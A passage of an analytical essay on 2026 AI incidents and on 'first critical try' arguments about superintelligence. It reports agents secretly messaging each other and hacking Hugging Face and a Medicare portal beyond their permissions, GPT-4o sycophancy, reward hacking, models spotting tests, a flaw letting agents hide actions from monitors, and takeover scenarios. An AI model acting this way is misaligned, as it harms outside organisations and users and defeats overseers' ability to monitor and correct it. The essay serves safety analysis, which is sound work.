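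OpenAI did measure the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, and it shelved the model. After the GPT-4o episode, it had promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception even when other results looked good. Shelving Astra is some evidence that it kept this promise, although the company was also under heavy scrutiny by then. Outsiders can't easily check the decision because, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out, the original report did not name the two evaluations. It is also impossible to tell whether releasing the model would have caused harm.

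Fixing one problem may also create another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence had also contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

The Hugging Face and Medicare failures happened while OpenAI was still developing or evaluating its models. Engineers can clamp a rocket to a test stand, but an agent that can reach the internet during a test is already operating under real conditions, so the test is itself a first attempt.

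The Hugging Face test was in one way riskier than a release, because OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining internet access against the rules. In early July, heavy activity by the agents crashed a shared server. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were. The rebuild restored the service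 without correcting the cause, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network, and the company connected this to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

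OpenAI has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. A fairer test would be whether the system catches a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has used to improve it.

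In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between the hack and the day the government took the portal offline:

- 54 days until 12 August, by which time OpenAI had found the incident in a review of past tests and training
- 29 days until 10 September, when it emailed the government
- 5 days until 15 September, when officials confirmed the weakness and closed the portal

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for security tips, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. But even an instant government response would have saved only five of the 88 days.

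Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the hack when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would look into why the government's systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the government might never have found out without the company's email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and that it would now notify people even with partial information.

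There are signs of improvement. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training reached the internet without permission.

Staff took about two and a half more hours to stop that training run. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause the activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was one of the most severe, they missed the target by about two hours.

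### Stopping a model and repairing the damage

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o by restoring an older version, which worked because that version still existed and did not have the same fault. A crashed program recovers in a similar way when it rolls back to a sound checkpoint. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April, which quickly reduced the harm. It began restoring the older version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

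None of this helped anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement, for example by leaving a job. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had reached all of them and led one in a million into a serious mistake, it would have harmed 500 people. OpenAI's account gives no count of the people the update harmed.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. This prevented further attacks by that model but did not repair Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could revoke stolen credentials but could not make exposed data secret again. The agents had obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it.

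The Medicare agent's run ended long before anyone knew about it, so recovery depended on telling the right people. Only the agency that ran the portal could repair it, and the agency did not know about the weakness. For the 83 days before OpenAI's email, a criminal could have found and used the same weakness. Afterwards, officials searched their logs for anything OpenAI had missed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the responsible minister also asked for the data to be moved to a newer, better-protected website.

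An unreleased model can be easier to deal with because its developer can withhold it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But this is true only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers during testing.

### How typical are these cases?

All four cases come from OpenAI, which also supplied most of the evidence. OpenAI may have had more failures than its competitors, or it may have looked harder and disclosed more. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach of an Australian government website, although its agents had hacked other organisations.

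The Hugging Face case has the best independent evidence. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and read the agents' reasoning in a large set of records. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they also relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. Hugging Face investigated too, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of the company's investigators, Adrien Carreira, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

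We can't work out from these cases how often new AI models fail, because nobody has published a count of the releases that went well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by early May 2025. If the withdrawn update was one of them and the others were sound, one in five failed. With so few updates, that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to 72 per cent.

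We know slightly more about agents in tests and training. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. If there were, say, 100 incidents in a billion runs, or one in 10 million, someone who watched a million runs would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an incident. The actual rate could be quite different, since the review was unfinished, many runs may have had no way to reach other organisations, and hundreds of runs contributed to the single attack on Hugging Face.

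Finding such rare incidents afterwards is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. OpenAI began the review because of the Hugging Face break-in and found the Medicare hack in the process. Companies that have had no such scare may have undiscovered incidents in their own records.

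### Pausing to find faults

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards good results) for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its security and moved staff to safety work. After the incident of 20 September, it stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with outside tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked.

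The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one, which protects many people who have never used OpenAI's products.

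These pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in its products, but they had not verified this.

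### Reporting, audits and safety cases

On 10 November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from an official review of the Medicare hack. One asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented mandatory reporting as settled. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings, so other organisations can't learn much from the review. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

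A duty to report would address only part of the delay. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare hack, and the government heard after 83. If OpenAI had had to notify the government within three days of discovery, the government would have heard after 57. Reporting rules on their own could discourage companies from looking for such incidents. Australia may reduce this problem by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported. Aviation's reporting scheme offers pilots similar protection.

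California and the European Union already require developers of the most advanced models to report some serious incidents. These laws focus on catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so they might not cover a hack that the Australian government called minor. It is also unclear how far they apply to a company's own tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company plans to comply with both laws, covers models it has released but only some risks from models it uses internally.

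Outside investigations are still mostly voluntary. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover the company's remedies. They also admitted considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. An investigator with legal powers, like the one that investigates American air crashes, would depend less on a company's goodwill.

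Another approach is to require a safety case before a company uses a new system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case for the GPT-4o update might have revealed the missing test, because OpenAI would have had to give evidence that the model was not sycophantic. But someone would still have had to recognize sycophancy as a danger.

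A safety case might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents and would probably have cited those tests as evidence, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about. A rule that applied only to public releases would have covered neither this break-in nor the Medicare hack, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for either one.

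## Do the lessons apply to AI that could overpower people?

Most of the lessons apply to AI that people can still switch off and repair. They apply less well to AI that could take control from people permanently, because the usual ways of making a technology reliable depend on people being able to recover from its failures. Nobody knows whether anyone will build such AI, or how much we can learn about it from today's models.

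### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument in a 2022 list of reasons why AI could kill everyone, and again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people at almost every mental task. It also concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

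1. Unless something stops them, companies will build AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If the developers have not aligned that AI, it will probably try, and succeed.
3. Nobody could then try again.
4. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to do this, so their methods must carry over from weak AI to AI that could kill them.
5. The difference between the two is large, and developers have a poor understanding of what happens inside their models.
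6. Engineers who understood their machines much better, such as the builders of Mars Observer, still failed when conditions changed.
7. Developers who use anything like current methods will therefore almost certainly fail.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 imply that there will be a first critical try, but how likely it is to fail depends on the other premises.

*Irretrievability* uses the fall of France in 1940 to explain how many small attempts can add up to one large one. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, and expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion by at least three days, but German troops got through faster. French soldiers fought many battles and could learn from each, but France could not go back to 1929 and plan its defences differently.

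Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems offer some lessons. He thinks Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without what NASA had learned from other missions, and that the question is whether people will have learned *enough*. He also accepts that some errors with a superintelligence might do little harm, and says he never proposed getting everything right from pure theory.

He compares the problem to trusting someone with money. Lending a person ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

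### Can people learn enough from weaker AI?

In a reply soon after the 2022 list appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical try, but expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before then, as they do in other fields. He also accused Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that people get one critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing before it. Since *Irretrievability* rejects the second claim, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people can learn before the critical try.

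Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, gave a fuller version of this reply in a comment under the essay. He thinks AI carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work with less capable AI can reduce this chance substantially. Researchers can experiment on the weaker AI, use it to do safety research, and use the time to strengthen the world's defences. Marks had argued earlier that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would let researchers study deception while it is easy to catch.

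However, some dangers might give no warning. Another commenter compared gradual AI progress with the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not have made the full explosion safe. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well only because it would lose a conflict might keep behaving well until it could win one.

How much people can learn from weaker models therefore depends on the kind of fault. These models can reveal a fault that grows gradually with capability, but they are much less likely to reveal one that appears only when AI has a real chance of taking over. Researchers can look for that kind of fault by making a model believe it has such a chance.

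### Can people avoid a critical try?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a critical try can be very safe. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the drinker could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but it is safe because poison is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith also cites the Moon landing as evidence that people can get a complex task right the first time if they can practise in similar but less dangerous conditions. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that people can't practise this way with it.

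He then asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. In his terms, AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it could kill or disempower everyone by trying. He distinguishes four kinds:

- *Unilateral:* one AI agent could take over without help from other agents.
- *Coordination:* a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- *Short-term correlation:* people would lose control if a group of agents all sought power within a short period, even without working together.
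- *Long-term correlation:* the same would happen if the agents sought power over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever has a unilateral advantage. They could do this by spreading power widely and improving their defences, so that the rest of the world stays stronger than any one agent. But the defences may depend on other AI. Stopping a superintelligent hacker, for example, might take a superintelligent security system, and the AI agents might then be able to take over if they all acted together.

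People could try to stop the agents from coordinating, for example by closing off private channels between them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that this is hard, because OpenAI's agents worked together even though the company had tried to isolate them. Those agents were far from able to take over the world, but superintelligent agents would be much more capable than they were.

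Even if AI agents could not communicate, they could still gain a short-term correlation advantage by seeking power at about the same time. A war might give many of them a reason to try at once, or one agent's attempt might prompt others to join in. Simultaneous attempts would resemble a common-cause failure. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to stop one before the next.

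Yudkowsky replies that a plan to avoid disaster doesn't remove the underlying danger, just as wings don't make an aeroplane weightless, and that everyone still dies if the plan fails. He also expects several superintelligent systems to bargain with one another and leave people out. His aeroplane comparison is fair, but it also supports his opponents, because wings do keep aeroplanes in the air. However, wings became reliable over many flights, including crashes that others could learn from.

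Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested two ways to improve people's chances in a comment under the essay. Very realistic tests would make the dangerous attempt less of a first attempt, and backups and monitoring could make it less critical by keeping a failure from becoming a catastrophe. Christiano's reply relies mainly on the first approach and Carlsmith's on the second.

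Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He would give people about a two in three chance of getting through one such try if ordinary optimism were the only other problem. With two independent tries, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 ≈ 56%

He thinks the actual chance of failure is more like 80 or 90 per cent if companies race one another through this period with their current plans. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on good rules first. These figures are his judgement, and he says he has no good way to calculate them.

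### Can history settle the question?

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Kraus (2025) argues that historical analogies are informative but can mislead, especially about a technology with no clear precedent. The book compares alignment with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. Kraus replies that AI differs from these technologies in ways that could make alignment easier as well as harder. For example, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors to superintelligence have so far largely been fairly harmless chat assistants.

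The record of first attempts supports Kraus on this point. Failure rates range from about 10 per cent in one count of rockets to 95 per cent in a small survey of first silicon, so the figure for AI could be high or low depending on which technology we compare it with. The record gives us good reason to take the possibility of a first failure seriously, but we cannot use it to estimate how probable one is.

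Kraus also questions whether there will be a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is powerful enough to end all further attempts. Without a sudden jump, people could use each generation to help make the next one safer. This is a good objection to a sudden-takeover scenario, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a sudden takeover. The invasion of France took weeks, and France still lost because its army could not adapt fast enough. With AI, the outcome depends on whether people can find and correct faults faster than AI becomes more dangerous.

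### Would a takeover also be a first attempt?

An AI system that tried to take over the world would also be doing something new, which might favour people if first attempts at complex tasks often fail. *Contra EY*, a 2022 response to Yudkowsky, asks whether AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. The system might need new weapons or factories that don't work the first time, and its failed tests could alert people. Kraus similarly doubts that superhuman AI could easily invent the microscopic self-replicating factories that the AI builds in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover.

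One answer is that in a conflict, both sides may be making a first attempt, and one of them usually wins. The German plan in 1940 was also new. An AI system's plan would only have to go less badly than people's response to it. The system might also meet some of the conditions that helped Apollo 11 succeed, since it could practise hacking and persuasion separately in its ordinary work, use existing tools, and wait for a good moment. A commenter on *Contra EY* agreed that AI would need plenty of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but was unsure it would be as slow as people.

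People may also have to stop more than one takeover attempt. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64 per cent. The attempts would probably not be independent, because people would learn from each failed one, but they might not learn enough to stop every later attempt.

Another commenter under *Irretrievability* pointed out that the weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A side that wins 70 per cent of individual rounds would win a best-of-five series 84 per cent of the time. Having only one round therefore helps whichever is weaker, people or AI.

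The objection is a good reason to expect that some early takeover attempts would fail and give people a warning, but a weaker reason to expect that all of them would fail, especially if the AI were capable enough to wait.

### The six conditions, applied to AI

AI does worst on reliable theory. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on aligning the first AI systems with the abilities of human experts, says developers are unlikely to be able to predict soon whether a particular attempt at alignment will work. It says their understanding will probably resemble today's machine learning more than today's aerospace engineering. Experience so far is more encouraging. Anthropic reported that models mostly seemed to do roughly what developers had trained them to do, and that the exceptions usually came from understandable mistakes in training. But this pattern in past models doesn't explain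 why future ones should follow it.

Yudkowsky thinks a good engineer would not start building AI that could overpower people without a better theory. He argues that an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because careful testing can't rescue a project without a design that people have reason to expect will work.

Developers can test many of a model's safeguards separately, such as its monitors and the restricted environment it runs in. Testing the parts of the model itself is much harder, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Still, Anthropic reported that in a 2025 trial, under fairly favourable conditions, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests of its behaviour would not easily have shown. But even good results for each part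 may be weak evidence about the whole. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in 2025 each looked beneficial alone, and the agents that reached Hugging Face combined several flaws in barriers that OpenAI had tested.

Tests can resemble some uses of an AI system more closely than others. OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra revealed unauthorised actions before release, while its tests of the GPT-4o update missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. Developers can fill that kind of gap by adding tests. But they can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to use a convincing imitation.

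There is good evidence that some failures are visible early. Anthropic found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, and adjusted the training to reduce it. The incidents of 2026 also served as warnings, and people survived them. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that an agent had hacked an Australian government portal, even though the agent does not seem to have had a long-term plan to hide what it had done.

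People have had a wide margin for error so far, and none of these failures came close to removing anyone's ability to respond. But the margin shrinks as people give AI more capability and access, and nobody knows how much is left. Before the Trinity test, Kenneth Bainbridge could plan for an explosion many times larger than the one he expected. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Spreading power and improving defences, as Carlsmith proposes, should still widen the margin.

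Developers often have time to correct a mistake. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day, and it paused some of its training twice in 2026. But in September of that year, it took more than two hours to stop a training run after an alert, which is slower than an agent can act. Companies may also choose not to use the time they have. Kokotajlo reports that in several of his group's war games, the AI systems warned that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the people playing chief executives ordered them to continue because rivals would otherwise get ahead. The games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, but real companies do face pressure from rivals.

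### When the system can recognise a test

An AI system must also behave the same way in tests as it does in use, a seventh condition that never comes up with rockets. Kokotajlo asks us to imagine a spacecraft whose software contains a value that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. If that value affected many other calculations, and nobody could read the code, successful tests would be poor evidence that the spacecraft was safe.

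Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and researchers have found that newer models tend to show more of it than older ones. A model that recognises a test might still behave as it would otherwise. If it behaves better, it isn't necessarily following a plan, since its training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognised tests, its chance of getting through 300 of them without misbehaving would be about 1 in 5 million. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, only 30 tests can reveal the problem, and the chance of a clean record rises to

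0.95^30 ≈ 21%

If the AI recognises 99 per cent of the tests, the chance is 86 per cent. A run of 300 trials without a failure no longer shows that the risk is below about 1 per cent, because most of the trials don't measure how the AI behaves in real use.

Machines have behaved differently during tests before, though only because people designed them to. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers can likewise monitor AI in ordinary use, which should catch many differences from its behaviour in tests. Monitoring would help less with a fault that appears only when the AI could take over, because developers might first see it too late.

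### What restoring a model cannot undo

A developer can replace a faulty model by loading an older set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This makes a model much easier to restore than a crashed rocket. But the older version might contain the same fault, just as a program's checkpoint can.

Restoring the weights also affects only the copies the developer controls. If a model had copied itself to other computers, those copies would keep running. The model might also have leaked data, written flawed software or helped to train its successor, and someone would have to find and repair each separately.

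People may also depend on the model too much to switch it off. Suppose a port uses AI to schedule its ships and no longer employs anyone who can do the job. Switching off the AI would shut down the port, so its managers would have a strong reason to keep using a model they knew was faulty. The port could reduce this problem by keeping a few trained schedulers, but it would have to pay them even in years when the AI worked well.

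### Anthropic's plan to catch and correct misalignment

*Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Its idea is that developers don't need to align a model correctly the first time if they can reliably notice when they have failed. The plan works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. They audit it several times during training, using many different methods.
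3. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again with a change.
4. They repeat this until they find no more signs, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.
5. They release the model gradually and monitor it, and return to step 3 if they see new signs.

Anthropic doesn't expect any one method to be reliable enough, but argues that about half a dozen good ones should be able to catch any plausible early system that is dangerously misaligned. If each of six methods independently missed a misaligned model 20 per cent of the time, all six would miss it about once in 16,000 times. But if a tenth of each method's misses came from a cause that made all six fail together, they would all miss it about once in 50 times.

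Repeating the cycle creates another problem, because developers stop when a model passes, and a model can pass by evading the audits. Let *a* be the chance that a newly trained model is aligned, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

(1 − *a*) × *m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*)

Suppose *m* is 1 in 100. If half of newly trained models are aligned, the chance that the accepted model is misaligned is about 1 per cent. If only 1 in 100 is aligned, the chance is about 50 per cent, even though the audits are just as good. The number of attempts would give developers a clue, since they would need about 50 on average instead of two. The formula leaves out the possibility that developers' changes between attempts gradually teach models to evade the audits.

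Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It thinks developers with excellent and varied methods might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times, while those with only two or three methods might fail after a few cycles.

Under this plan, developers recover from a failure by stopping the model, going back to an earlier stage and retraining it. The plan therefore assumes that they will detect misalignment before it does irreversible harm, that the earlier stage is sound, and that the model has not tampered with the audits or the training. It also assumes that competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

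NASA lost Viking 1 because an update damaged the link engineers needed to fix the mistake. Developers could face a similar problem if they let AI maintain the software that monitors it, and they will be tempted to do so as AI does more of their research. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping audits and old versions of a model on systems the model cannot reach, but agents in 2026 had already reached systems that were supposed to be closed to them.

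Anthropic wrote in 2025 that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment". The break-ins of 2026 make that claim harder to defend, but people eventually noticed them and changed their safeguards, which is how the plan is meant to work.

*Putting up Bumpers* covers only early AI systems. Anthropic expects the plan's main assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. It thinks that by then developers will probably have early systems that should be able to automate significant parts of safety research. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell which of its solutions were right. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out AI that is capable enough to help and aligned well enough to be safe. *Putting up Bumpers* is therefore a plan for preparing better before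 a critical try with superintelligence, and it doesn't show that people would survive one.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much of what people learn from weak AI will carry over to stronger AI, whether deception will appear while it is still easy to catch, and whether any single system will get far enough ahead to take over. Experiments and experience could settle some of this, though perhaps not before developers have to decide.

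People also disagree about who has to prove their case while the facts remain uncertain. Yudkowsky thinks developers should not build superintelligence until they have a design that should work for well-understood reasons. One commenter on his essay thought the burden of proof fell on anyone who predicts that a future step will differ crucially from all earlier ones, because forecasts of sudden, unprecedented change deserve suspicion.

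We can reject confident predictions of disaster and still ask developers for strong evidence of safety. Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. Kraus calls this premature, but also says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

The table lists the main lessons and marks whether people mostly disagree about the facts or about the burden of proof.

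| Lesson | Condition it needs | Does AI meet the condition? | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the faults that failures reveal | People survive the failures | Yes, while AI is too weak to take over | Facts: how much carries over to stronger AI |
| Start from a reliable theory | The theory predicts behaviour in new conditions | No | Burden of proof: whether developers need one before they proceed |
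| Rehearse before the real attempt | The rehearsal resembles real use | Partly for ordinary use, but not for a real chance of takeover | Facts: whether imitations are close enough |
| Treat a clean test record as evidence of safety | The system behaves the same way in tests and in use | Less certain as models get better at recognising tests | Facts: how often behaviour differs |
| Use several checks | The checks don't share faults | Doubtful when similar models check one another | Facts: how many misses have a shared cause |
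| Leave a margin for error | No single failure is final | Yes so far | Facts: whether any AI will be able to take over |
| Restore an earlier version | A sound version exists, and the harm stops when it returns | Often for the model itself, but not for copies or outside effects | Facts: whether developers will notice in time |
| Protect the recovery channel | The channel doesn't depend on the system it repairs | Only if developers keep AI away from its own safeguards | Facts: whether they can do this with very capable AI |
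| Wait if waiting teaches something | People use the time to learn | Partly, since OpenAI found new flaws during a pause in 2026 | Burden of proof: who has to justify going ahead or waiting |
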